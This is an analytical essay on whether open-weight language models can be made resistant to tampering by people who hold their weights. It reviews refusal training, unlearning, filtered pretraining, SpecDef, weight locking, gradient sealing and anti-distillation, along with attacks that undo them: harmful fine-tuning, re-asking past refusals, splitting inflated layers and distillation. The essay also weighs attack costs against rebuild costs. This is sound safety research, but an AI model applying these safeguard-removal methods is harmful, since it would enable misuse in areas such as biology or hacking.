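# Whether an open-weight model can be made to resist a determined person who holds its weights

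## What would it mean for a model to resist someone who holds its weights?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, numbers set during training that determine how strongly each unit of the network affects the units after it. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. It is an open-weight model because, according to the Chinese news report *Kimi K3正式开源* (凤凰网科技, 2026), Moonshot released all of them online in July 2026 for developers to download and build on under a licence. A weight holder is anyone with a full copy of the weights, who can run, inspect and change the model on their own machines with nobody watching.

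Developers have decent reasons to publish a model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey for governments by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of building a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars. Published weights let people without that money study a strong model, adapt it to a minority language, or run it on records that must stay on site. But the report also warns that the safeguards of open-weight models "are easier to remove". How much easier, and whether a developer can do anything about it, depends a good deal on what it means for a safeguard to hold.

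### Training, and why outside filters do not bind a weight holder

Pretraining comes first. The developer starts from more or less random weights and runs an enormous body of text through the network. At each point an algorithm compares the network's guess at the next fragment of text with the fragment that really follows, and the size of the error is the loss. One training step takes a batch of examples, works out for every weight which small change would reduce the loss, and makes that change:

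θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is all the weights, L is the loss, ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues.

Fine-tuning applies the same arithmetic to a model that has already been pretrained, usually with far fewer examples. Developers use it to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant. A weight holder can fine-tune on any examples, because the update rule is the same whether L measures error on legal contracts or on fraudulent emails. Fine-tuning can also be inexpensive, since a technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Some weight holders skip training and stop refusals by editing the model's activations,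 the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Tampering is any change to weights or activations that undoes a safeguard or adds a harmful capability. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard built into the weights makes tampering difficult or expensive.

A developer who keeps the weights private has other tools. Requests arrive at the developer's own servers, where programs can screen questions and answers, and staff can read logs and ban accounts. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), states that monitoring, classifiers and bans all need control over access to the model. A weight holder runs the model with their own software and can leave out any filter the developer shipped with the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper,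 O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such filters trivial to disable.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai can guard the copy of its open-weight model GLM-5.2 that it hosts, but those protections don't apply when someone runs the weights on their own hardware. The model's built-in safeguards added little in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, where it refused none of the offensive-hacking or dual-use biology tasks.

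AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* recommends filters outside the model to guard against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and for firms that want to build safeguards into their own products. But a determined person who holds the weights can remove those filters, so only what is inside the weights can resist them.

### Three ways to build a safeguard into the weights

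Suppose a few hundred documents on the web contain the recipe for a poison, and a developer wants to publish a model that will not help anyone make it.

In refusal training, the developer pretrains the model on everything, including the recipe, and then fine-tunes it on examples of politely declining requests of this sort. The recipe is still in the weights, and the fine-tuning changes only whether the model gives it out. A weight holder who wants the recipe only has to train the model to stop refusing, using examples that need not contain the recipe. Sometimes even this retraining is unnecessary. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task in AISI's tests, the testers got past the refusal by asking again a few times.

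Unlearning targets the recipe itself. The developer trains the same pretrained model further so that its output on the poison and the related chemistry becomes wrong or scrambled, while its performance elsewhere stays the same. Asked for the recipe, the model produces nonsense, but this is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. Jain and colleagues, quoted at the head of *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), found that "fine-tuning rarely alters the underlying model capabilities". It tends to add a thin "wrapper" over them, and a little more training can revive the capabilities underneath. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the safeguards of its day, described both refusal training and unlearning as trivial to remove with a few steps of fine-tuning, and proposed a method intended to do better.

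Filtered pretraining acts earlier, because the developer deletes the relevant documents before the model trains on them. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biology text that stands in for weapons knowledge. They flagged every document containing two or more terms from a keyword list, and in one version of the pipeline a small classifier then reviewed the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. In our example, the weights would hold no recipe to uncover, so a weight holder would have to find the chemistry elsewhere and train it in, which takes longer. Their filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (fragments of text) of hostile fine-tuning, whereas safeguards added after pretraining had typically failed within several hundred steps.

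A weight holder who already has dangerous information can still paste it into a filtered model's prompt, and in experiments the filtered models could use information supplied this way. Filtering also seems to suit some harms better than others. Casper and colleagues review the evidence and conclude that it works for whole technical fields but poorly for general tendencies such as toxicity. They leave open whether it works for skills that attackers and defenders share, such as hacking.

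### The game and the attack cost

Comparing such different safeguards requires a common test, which is usually a game between a developer and an attacker. The developer publishes weights θ. The attacker then uses any procedure within a budget B, such as fine-tuning, editing activations, feeding in documents, or some combination. The attacker wins if the resulting system exceeds a stated level of harmful performance and remains useful.

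The attacker has the advantage of moving second. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Few Steps Further* that the developer commits to one defence before release, while the attacker sees the weights and then decides how long to train. A developer therefore cannot win by training longer, because the attacker can respond by training longer still.

The usefulness condition rules out trivial successes by both developers and attackers. Tamirisa and colleagues observe that a developer could get perfect tamper resistance by overwriting the weights with noise, but the model would then be useless. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that tampering can also yield models that score as very harmful but are too damaged to give anyone practical help. Their toolkit for testing tamper resistance, *TamperBench*, therefore counts an attack as successful only if the model loses no more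 than 10% of its score on a general knowledge and reasoning exam.

Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, wrote an early formal version, in which the developer sets the harm threshold φ and the attacker has a limited number of training steps. Following them in spirit, but allowing every procedure P and every kind of expense, one can define the attack cost:

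C = the smallest cost(P) for which h(P(θ)) ≥ φ and u(P(θ)) ≥ (1 − δ)·u(θ)

The function h scores harmful performance, u scores general usefulness, and δ is the tolerated loss, 0.1 in the TamperBench rule. The attacker wins exactly when B is at least C. C combines the compute, data and skilled labour the attacker needs. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson et al., 2022) proposed increasing all three for anyone adapting a public model to harm. C cannot exceed what it would take to rebuild the capability without the released weights, since the attacker can always choose not to use them.

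Because C is defined as the smallest cost, it is set by the cheapest procedure that exists, including any that nobody has thought of yet. A successful attack shows that C is no higher than what that attack cost, but a failed attack shows only that one procedure did not work at one price. Experiments can therefore lower the estimate of C with confidence, but can support a high estimate only indirectly, through the failure of many varied and competent attempts.

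Most papers count training steps, but the price of a step depends on the model. One step on a model of 7 billion weights, the size O'Brien and colleagues used, takes a tiny fraction of the computing that one step on Kimi K3 would. Also, h is always a stand-in for how much a model would help someone do harm. Hossain and colleagues use a score from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing an answer to a harmful request is. Tamirisa and colleagues use, among other tests, 3,668 multiple-choice questions on knowledge closely related to hazardous knowledge. A model can score above either threshold and still be of little help to a would-be poisoner, or score below it and help in a way the test does not measure.

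### Three senses of "achievable in principle"

People who ask whether tamper resistance is achievable in principle may have quite different claims in mind.

The most demanding sense of resistance is absolute, meaning that no attacker can succeed, whatever resources they use, so C is infinite. Rosati and colleagues define something close to this as "strong resistance", in which harmfulness stays below φ however many steps the attacker trains. Their definition covers only ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so a model could satisfy it and still be made harmful by some other procedure.

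A computational claim is weaker, because C may be finite as long as it exceeds any computing power that anyone could assemble. Encryption is secure in this sense. Trying all 2^128 values of a 128-bit key would certainly find the right one, but nobody has enough computing power to do it.

The economic claim is that removing a model's safeguards takes more resources than the attackers of concern will spend. Rosati and colleagues call their version "weak resistance". *Representation Noising* (2024), a later proposal for such a defence, counts a defence as viable if the attacker would need more training steps than their time or computing allows. Casper and colleagues think practical methods can achieve no more than this. Enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any model's safeguards, they argue, so the aim is to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous".

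An example with invented figures shows how much these claims differ. Suppose an unprotected model crosses the harm threshold after 100 fine-tuning steps at $1 each, so C is about $100. A new safeguard raises the requirement to 40,000 steps, and the attacker now also needs $10,000 worth of specialised text and $50,000 worth of an expert's time, which brings C to $100,000. A fraud ring with $5,000 cannot afford the attack, but an organisation with $1 million can, and would have 90% of its money left. The safeguard fails in the absolute sense because some attacker can break it, and in the computational sense because existing machines can easily run 40,000 steps. It succeeds in the economic sense against the fraud ring, which is enough if that is the only attacker the developer worries about.

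The defense has done its job unless somebody finds a different procedure that costs $3,000. In that case, C was $3,000 all along, and the ring can afford it.

### Who the attackers are

An economic claim about resistance means little unless we say which attackers it covers. Some people who hold the weights intend no harm. Hossain and colleagues distinguish accidental from malicious tampering. For example, a firm may fine-tune a model on its own harmless data to make it better at some task, and weaken its refusals as a side effect. Many other users, as Bengio and colleagues say, have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove a safeguard. The rest include hobbyists, criminals and well-funded organisations. Bengio and colleagues say those who might steal the weights of private models range "from amateur hackers to nation-states", and there is no reason to think the range is narrower for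 weights that are free to download. The financial budgets of weight holders differ by many orders of magnitude.

Whoever pays C can publish the tampered copy, and everyone else then only has to download it. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their guardrails. In the example above, the fraud ring's $5,000 is enough if the organisation with $1 million uploads its tampered model. So a claim that a safeguard is too expensive for unskilled attackers to remove also depends on skilled attackers not publishing the models they tamper with.

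Honest users also want to fine-tune the model, which makes defending it harder. Rosati and colleagues list "trainability" as an optional condition on a good defence: the protected model should learn harmless new tasks about as quickly as an unprotected one. Otherwise, they expect people with no bad intentions to start breaking the defence to get their work done. To meet this condition, a developer needs weights that the same update rule can easily adapt to medical note-taking but can barely adapt to making poisons.

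## Can any model that can still learn be retrained toward a harmful goal?

It may be impossible to build a model that adapts readily to medical note-taking but barely at all to making poisons. The argument is that gradient training lowers whatever loss the trainer picks, regardless of why they picked it, and that harmful and harmless tasks use mostly the same skills. So if people can adapt a model to harmless tasks, they can adapt it to harmful ones too.

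This conclusion underlies the remark by Casper and colleagues that enough fine-tuning undoes any safeguard. They support it with a series of experiments in which fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour, but they don't offer a proof. "Enough" could cover a wide range of amounts, some of them very small. The November update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research that reversed tamper-resistance techniques with fewer than 100 examples.

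### The steps of the argument

Each training step moves the weights against the gradient of the loss L. For a small enough learning rate η, one step changes the loss by about −η‖∇L‖², so the loss falls unless the gradient is zero, whatever L measures. But each decrease is small, and the formula doesn't determine how many steps the trainer will need. A model can also lower its loss by memorising the examples without learning the skill behind them, so an attacker needs data that contain the skill, or most of it.

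If a toxicologist and a poisoner download the same model and fine-tune it on the same textbook with the same settings, they run the same computation and get the same weights. A safeguard inside the model therefore can't distinguish between them. It can respond only to the training examples, so it can block toxicology for everybody or for nobody. Blocking everybody may be a fair trade for some subjects, even though legitimate users such as the toxicologist lose a tool.

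Whether harmful and harmless work share the same skills is an empirical question, and the answer varies by field. Hacking is probably the extreme case, since finding a flaw to fix it and finding a flaw to exploit it are nearly the same job. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) reports something similar for behaviour, finding that the interventions operators use to steer an open-weight model toward safety often let malicious users steer it the other way. In chemistry, a model that helps a poisoner has to read technical prose, follow a procedure, convert units and notice mistakes, as a tutor does, and may need only a handful of additional facts. Harmless work hardly ever needs the synthesis route of one particular compound, so a defence that blocks a single capability has its best chance with isolated facts like that.

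A developer can try to prevent harmful retraining by publishing a model that nobody can train at all, or one that resists training only on the dangerous subject.

### A model that nobody can train

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes SpecDef, a method that hinders retraining by limiting the usable learning rate. Where the loss curves sharply, a large training step overshoots and makes the model worse, so sharper curvature requires smaller steps. SpecDef multiplies the largest components of a few weight matrices by a factor α and inserts a layer beside each matrix that cancels the change. The model's outputs stay the same, and its benchmark scores change by no more than about a point even when α is a billion. But the curvature becomes so large that any stable learning rate is too low for the updates to have a numerical effect.

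One test of SpecDef used a Llama model with 8 billion weights whose biology knowledge had been suppressed by unlearning. Without SpecDef, 20 to 120 steps of fine-tuning brought the knowledge back, depending on the learning rate. With SpecDef's α set to 10,000, the model broke down within about a dozen steps at every learning rate tested.

Rosati and colleagues then found a way around their own defence, SpecDef. An attacker can split an inflated layer into k layers, each of which carries only the k-th root of the inflation. If α is a million, the attacker can use three layers inflated by 100 each, and in that test the Llama model relearned the biology in about 100 steps. When they inflated every layer of a much smaller model, with 360 million weights, the attacker had to make it four to ten times larger, depending on α. At the top of that range, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes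 and each step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. They prove, under standard assumptions about the network, that the same method defeats a broad class of defences that work by slowing training. The attacker may not need it against SpecDef, because multiplying each inflated layer by its neighbour recovers the original.

*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) exploits the fact that training a network takes more memory than running it. A running network can discard each layer's intermediate results once the next layer has used them, but training must keep them to calculate the slope. Sakamoto and colleagues replace certain blocks of the network with long chains of thin layers that contain about as many weights and compute nearly the same function. People who run the model notice little, but training it takes far more memory.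 The team tried to defeat the lock by training only some of the weights, by using LoRA, and by training ordinary blocks to imitate the chains, but none of these made adaptation efficient again. The lock is therefore sturdier than SpecDef, although it hinders harmless fine-tuning just as much.

Both teams leave out attackers who train a new network to copy the released model, a technique called distillation. These attackers matter most to an argument about what is possible in principle, because anyone who can run a useful model can also distill it. The attacker runs the released model, the teacher, on a large body of text and records the probability it gives to each possible next token. The attacker then trains the new network, the student, to produce the same probabilities. The student has ordinary weights, so the teacher's resistance to fine-tuning does not carry over, and the attacker can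 fine-tune the student on anything.

Sakamoto and colleagues estimate that distilling a comparable model costs on the same order as pretraining one, and concede that "no defense can withstand an attacker at that budget". A lock that made distillation the cheapest attack would achieve about as much as any lock could. An attacker can spend less by training a smaller student, which will usually be less capable, or by sharing the cost with others who want the same copy.

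Dionicio, Elahi and colleagues (2025), in *Undistillable Open Language Models with Teacher Scrambling*, try to block this route. They assume that the attacker holds weights that nobody can modify, and they train the teacher so that its ranking of candidate tokens is no longer useful to a student, while the teacher still performs its tasks. Students of the scrambled teacher did worse than students trained with label smoothing, an ordinary method that needs no teacher. In label smoothing, the training target puts most of the probability on the correct token and spreads the rest evenly over the others. *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information* (2025) justifies this comparison on the grounds that a copier has no incentive to use the teacher if copying it cannot beat label smoothing.

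That reasoning has a gap when the attacker holds the weights. Label smoothing needs the correct answers, but an attacker who lacks them can have the locked model write them, and the model must write good answers to stay useful. Scrambling removes the extra information in the probabilities but leaves the text, which is what models are normally trained on. An attacker with the weights can also copy the model by training new layers to reproduce what the old ones compute, which is roughly how Sakamoto and colleagues built their lock.

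*Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) applies this general kind of scrambling to two open-weight models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B, tuning them to mislead their students. The tuned Gemma scored 0.649 on one mathematics test, against 0.639 for the original, so the tuning did not weaken the teacher on that test. But it was aimed at two particular small students, and an attacker can choose a different one. *Towards Undistillable Models* reports that a range of distillation methods defeated every earlier training defence it tested, on image classifiers. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) protects a model by changing how the developer's software picks each token, which does nothing against a weight holder who runs different software.

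Defenses against distillation can make copying a model less efficient, perhaps much less. They can't make a useful model impossible to learn from, because the answers that make it useful can also be used to train another model.

### Blocking one subject and leaving the rest

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, try to stop a model from learning a forbidden subject while leaving it able to learn everything else, which is closer to what honest users need. Ordinary unlearning suppresses what a model already knows. Their method is meant to work even if the model never knew the subject and the developer has not seen the data used to teach it.

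They begin by bounding the effect of one training step, which to a first approximation raises the forbidden score by at most η·K·‖g‖. Here η is the learning rate, K limits how fast the score can change, and g is the part of the attacker's gradient that points in directions relevant to the forbidden subject. Training a model to give bad answers on that subject need not shrink g, so two models can give identical outputs on release and still learn at very different speeds afterwards. In one of their tests, an unlearning method called RMU lowered a Qwen model's forbidden score to 0.032, and 100 steps of fine-tuning raised it to 0.257.

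Their method, gradient sealing, works on gates, units inside the network whose response curve is almost flat when their input u is strongly negative. In training, the gradient that passes through a gate gets multiplied by the slope of that curve. If the developer can push u far into the flat region whenever the forbidden subject comes up, little of the attacker's gradient gets through. The developer fine-tunes a disposable copy of the model on forbidden examples, notes which gates respond most strongly, goes back to the original weights and minimises

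L = L_suppress + λ_s·L_seal + λ_r·L_retain

L_suppress penalises forbidden answers, and L_retain protects normal performance. L_seal is the average of max(0, u − τ)² over the chosen gates, with a threshold τ below zero, so it falls to zero once every chosen gate is in the flat region. The two λ values set the balance between the terms.

Most of the tests concern invented authors, so no model could have learned about them beforehand. Li and colleagues trained each model on 180 of these authors and made 20 others the forbidden subject. They wrote 20 questions and answers for each forbidden author and gave ten to the developer and ten to the attacker. The developer never saw the attacker's examples but did have others about the same authors, which makes the test a good deal easier than keeping out a whole unfamiliar topic. For hazardous knowledge, they used Zephyr-7B, which already had that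 knowledge, and divided the source documents between the two sides, giving each about 12,200 for biology and 500 for hacking.

The table gives the highest forbidden score the attacker reached at any checkpoint where the model kept at least 90% of its original usefulness, the same threshold as in TamperBench. For the invented authors, the score is the share of each answer, counting back from its end, that the model predicts token for token. For biology and hacking, it is accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing gets about 25%.

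| Model and forbidden subject | No defence (%) | Gradient sealing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, invented authors | 50.1 | 27.9 |
| Llama 3B, invented authors | 50.8 | 3.8 |
| Llama 8B, invented authors | 53.7 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, invented authors | 6.8 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, invented authors | 66.1 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, invented authors | 98.5 | 98.4 |
| Zephyr 7B, biology | 66.0 | 35.0 |
| Zephyr 7B, hacking | 44.1 | 30.9 |

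The results for invented authors are inconsistent. Sealing did not protect the largest Qwen model, and the attacker got further with the sealed 8B Llama than with the undefended one. The 90% rule probably explains much of this. After five passes through the attacker's data, the sealed and undefended 3B Llama models had almost the same raw scores, 19.9% and 19.4%, so the sealed model seems to have learned the facts about as well but lost too much usefulness for those checkpoints to count. That counts as a success for the defence under the rules, but a fragile one, since an attacker might avoid the damage by training more carefully.

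Most of the improvement in the biology and hacking rows comes from unlearning of any kind. After 125 steps, gradient sealing held biology accuracy to 34.1%, compared with 34.8% for RMU, an unlearning method that does not seal anything.

Li and colleagues examined one attack on the 2B Qwen model in detail. The sealed model scored lower than the undefended model throughout the attack, but its score rose by 2.0 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for the undefended model. They acknowledge that this does not show slower learning. The attack also moved the average slope of the sealed gates about 70% of the way back to its original value. Sealed models could still learn harmless material. After two passes through economics material, three of them had a loss within 0.005 of their undefended counterparts.

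Each of these attacks was ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights for 130 or 150 steps, with a single random seed. In the tests on invented authors, Li and colleagues chose the learning rate on the undefended model and reused it against every defence. No attacker trained for thousands of steps, searched for a better learning rate against the sealed model, or attacked the gates directly. Unlearning can resist fine-tuning at one setting and fail at another. In Rosati and colleagues' tests, which used a different model and different training data, a model treated with RMU recovered its biology knowledge within about 40 steps at a learning rate only slightly higher than the one Li and colleagues used. Li and colleagues say that they tested practical fine-tuning, not unlimited retraining, and that their defence relies on the attacker's data using the same internal pathways as the developer's.

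Gradient sealing is evidence that a developer can make a model less likely to learn a particular set of facts for a short while. It doesn't contradict the retrainability argument, which allows for models that learn some subjects more slowly than others. Invented authors are also among the easiest subjects to isolate, because nothing else a model does depends on them.

### Learning without touching the weights

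Even if a defense perfectly blocked weight updates, the model could still learn from text in its prompt. When someone pastes in a contract that the model has never seen and asks which clause covers late payment, the model uses the new information without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. It works the same way on a chemistry manual, which is why the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained could still use dangerous information from the prompt.

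Locks like SpecDef cannot help here, almost by construction, because they are designed to leave the model's outputs unchanged for every input, including a prompt that contains a manual. Gradient sealing does change outputs on the forbidden subject, but its sealing term targets the gradient, which a person who only writes prompts never computes.

A developer could train the model to misread or ignore text on the dangerous subject. But like refusal, this behaviour is built into the weights, so a weight holder can try to fine-tune it away. To prevent that, the developer would also have to make the weights untrainable, and the attacker could still turn to distillation. In-context learning is limited because the attacker must already have the text, it must fit in the prompt, and some skills probably can't be learned from reading a manual alone. In-context learning may therefore give an attacker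 less than fine-tuning would, but it takes almost no effort.

### What is left is the price

The argument rules out absolute resistance for any useful model that people can run, because some procedure with a finite cost always reaches the harmful capability. This holds even without the premise about shared skills, since a weight holder can always discard the weights and train a new model. The argument also rules out resistance comparable to encryption for any capability that some developer has already trained, because C can't exceed the cost of rebuilding, and the developer has shown that somebody can pay that. Separate theorems address whether cryptography could raise the cost of unlocking a hidden capability to that ceiling.

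The premise about shared skills suggests that starting from the released weights is much cheaper than starting from nothing, because most of what the attacker needs is already there, but it doesn't establish how much cheaper. A Llama model that recovers its biology knowledge 20 training steps after unlearning and a model trained on filtered data that resists for 10,000 steps can both be retrained, and the argument applies equally to each. Rosati and colleagues and Sakamoto and colleagues in effect accept this when they exclude attackers who can afford to pretrain or distil a model. Their claims are economic, and judging them requires knowing both what the attack costs with the weights and what the same capability would cost without them.

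## How much would it cost to rebuild the capability without the released weights?

A person who downloads a protected model can still get the harmful capability without it, by training a model themselves or adapting somebody else's. The rebuild cost, R, is the least they would have to spend to do so.

Since the attacker can always ignore the released weights, the attack cost C can never be larger than R, however the safeguard works.

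The release gives an attacker a head start of R − C, where R is the cost of building the capability without the weights and C is the cost of getting it from the unprotected model. Suppose it costs $100 to turn an unprotected model into a fraud assistant and $50,000 to build an equally good one without it. The head start is $49,900. A perfect safeguard would remove all of it but could not raise the cost of an attack above $50,000, because fraudsters would then build their own model. If R is only $3,000, a perfect safeguard adds $2,900. The hypothetical safeguard that raised the cost of an attack to $100,000 could only have done so if nobody could get the same capability for less elsewhere.

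If the usefulness condition in the definition of C also applied to R, the ceiling would be far too high, because someone planning a poisoning doesn't need a model that can also do unrelated tasks such as drafting contracts. For the ceiling, both routes should only have to produce a system good enough for the harmful task.

### Cheaper routes than training from nothing

Developers of leading models spend hundreds of millions of dollars on them, and it is tempting to take that figure for R. But the attacker also has cheaper options:

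R = min(R_scratch, R_narrow, R_other)

R_scratch is the cost of training a comparable model from random weights. R_narrow is the cost of training a smaller or more specialised model that learns only the harmful task and whatever that task depends on. R_other is the cost of starting from another open-weight model that has a weak safeguard or none.

How much an attacker saves by training only on text relevant to one crime depends on the field. The saving could be large, because pretraining covers a vast amount of text unrelated to any given crime. But a model learns general skills from that text, such as following a procedure or noticing a mistake, and a network trained only on a few hundred documents about poisons would not learn enough language to make sense of them.

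*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Epoch AI, compares DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, with smaller open models trained on its answers. The smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 83.9% on a set of mathematics problems, against 97.3% for R1. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions where guessing gets about 25%, it scored 33.8% against R1's 71.5%. The smaller models were already pretrained, so these scores don't show what it would cost to build a narrow model from scratch. They do suggest that a small model can retain a well-defined skill much better than broad expert knowledge. Writing scam messages is probably more like the mathematics problems, and troubleshooting an unfamiliar laboratory procedure more like GPQA.

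For language models, R_other is usually the smallest term. It is the lowest attack cost among the other open models, since each model's attack cost already includes the cost of anything the attacker has to teach it. The safeguard on one model therefore can't protect a capability better than the safeguard on the least protected model of similar ability.

Someone rebuilding the capability could start from one of the thousands of models on Hugging Face without guardrails. Most are presumably weaker than a leading model, so it matters how long a leader stays ahead. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that since January 2026 the most capable open models have lagged the best closed ones by about four months on average. A capability that first appears in a closed model tends to be downloadable within about half a year. If even one of the developers who catch up releases a model without tamper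 resistance, R drops to roughly the cost of fine-tuning that model.

This makes tamper resistance most valuable to a developer whose open model is well ahead of other open models, and worth very little to one who is catching up. Each developer's protection also depends on the others. If everyone who released a model above some level of ability used a strong safeguard, R_other would rise for all of them, but a single exception would bring it back down.

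OpenAI made this kind of comparison before it released its open-weight model, gpt-oss, in 2025. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, the company fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks and concluded that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models, open or closed. In the terms used here, OpenAI judged that the head start was small. Including closed models in the baseline is questionable, since their developers can still monitor and ban users. Transformer objects that the baseline shifts because each release becomes part of the comparison for the next one. A series of developers could therefore each truthfully find a small head start while R falls a long way.

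### Compute, data and skilled labour

R has the same parts as C, and the main obstacle depends on the route. For someone who trains a leading model from scratch, it is computing power. For someone who starts from another open model, computing costs little, and the main obstacles are finding the right data and knowing how to use it.

An expense the attacker must pay with or without the released weights adds nothing to the head start. Suppose the attacker needs specialised texts that cost $10,000 to assemble. If the released model never learned that material, C and R both include the $10,000. If the model did learn it and refusal training merely covers it up, the attacker saves $10,000 by using the release. Filtered pretraining removes the data part of the head start but leaves the computing part, because the attacker still gets a model that can read and reason.

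Data is often a small part of the cost. The documents that O'Brien and colleagues filtered out came from the kind of text that developers collect in bulk, much of it from the public web, so other people can find them too. The data also doesn't have to be openly harmful. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that training an open model on the outputs of models with strong safeguards can make it more capable of harm. Data is probably an obstacle only where the knowledge was never written down or never left a private laboratory.

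Training on another model's outputs also saves compute. In its essay on catching up, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that a company can use this method to match a stronger model across a broad range of tasks with several times less compute, and can save much more if it wants only a narrow capability. The amount of text needed isn't enormous either, since about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1.

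Skilled labour is harder to price. According to the same essay, junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. The essay also gives the example of a small team of academics that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Copying something that others have shown to be possible might typically take a handful of competent people half a year, but AlphaFold 2 is only one case, and failed attempts are less likely to be remembered.

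The price of a single training run also leaves out the failed runs. Most of the computing that AI companies buy goes into experiments, and Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two of the Chinese companies that are catching up, still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. Somebody who has to work out the training recipe pays for those experiments, while somebody who can download it avoids most of that expense.

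### The falling price of a model like Evo 2

Evo 2 is a good case for estimating R because its developers published almost everything a rebuild would need. It works like a language model but predicts the next nucleotide, one of the four chemical letters of DNA. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* (2025) reports that the American nonprofit and its partners trained Evo 2 on more than 9.3 trillion nucleotides, using over 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips for several months. They released the data, the code and the weights. About a year later, people had downloaded the data more than 48,000 times, according to Arc Institute's *Evo 2*.

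The training cost was about $10 million, a rough estimate that fits Arc's disclosure that it used 2,000 chips for "several months". Four months would be about 5.8 million chip-hours, or $11.5 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

Nobody has to pay this cost for Evo 2, because its weights are public, though Arc did leave pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data. Evo 2 stands in here for a hypothetical model of the same kind that has no unprotected rival and has the strongest possible safeguard, one that costs as much to break as training the model again. On the day of release, breaking that safeguard would cost $10 million.

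After that its value falls, because training gets cheaper. If the cost drops by a factor f every year, it reaches a given target after

t = ln($10 million ÷ target) ÷ ln f

years. A common pair of assumptions is that hardware gives 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year, and that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 3. Multiplied together, these make f = 4.2. With hardware alone, Evo 2 would cost $100,000 after 13.7 years and $10,000 after 20.5. With both, it would take 3.2 years and 4.8 years.

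Newer estimates of both rates are higher. Epoch AI now estimates that the computing power bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Anson Ho's February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, surveys estimates of software progress and gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The older figure of 3 times a year, which Ho also worked on, covered only pretraining.

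| Assumed yearly fall in cost | Years to $100,000 | Years to $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4× (hardware, older figure) | 13.7 | 20.5 |
| 1.49× (hardware, newest figure) | 11.5 | 17.3 |
| 2.98× (newest hardware, software at 2×) | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 4.2× (older hardware, software at 3×) | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 14.9× (newest hardware, software at 10×) | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 74.5× (newest hardware, software at 50×) | 1.1 | 1.6 |

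Arc published Evo 2 in February 2025, almost two years ago. If the cost of a rebuild falls by a factor of 4.2 each year, it would be around $750,000 now and would reach $100,000 in the spring of 2028. At Ho's best-guess rate, it would have fallen below $100,000 in about November 2026.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, gives even higher estimates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper measures how fast the computing needed to match an existing capability has fallen, which is the right quantity for R because an attacker who rebuilds a capability is catching up. MIRI estimates that the computing needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year from 2023 to 2025, depending on how it averages, and expects a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an interval from 2 to 200.

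An interval from 2 to 200 is too wide to be much use for planning, and there are reasons to think the faster rates overstate the attacker's ability in this case.

Much of the measured progress in software may come from better training data, including text written by stronger models. Someone rebuilding a language model can use such data, but someone rebuilding the best genome model has no stronger one to learn from.

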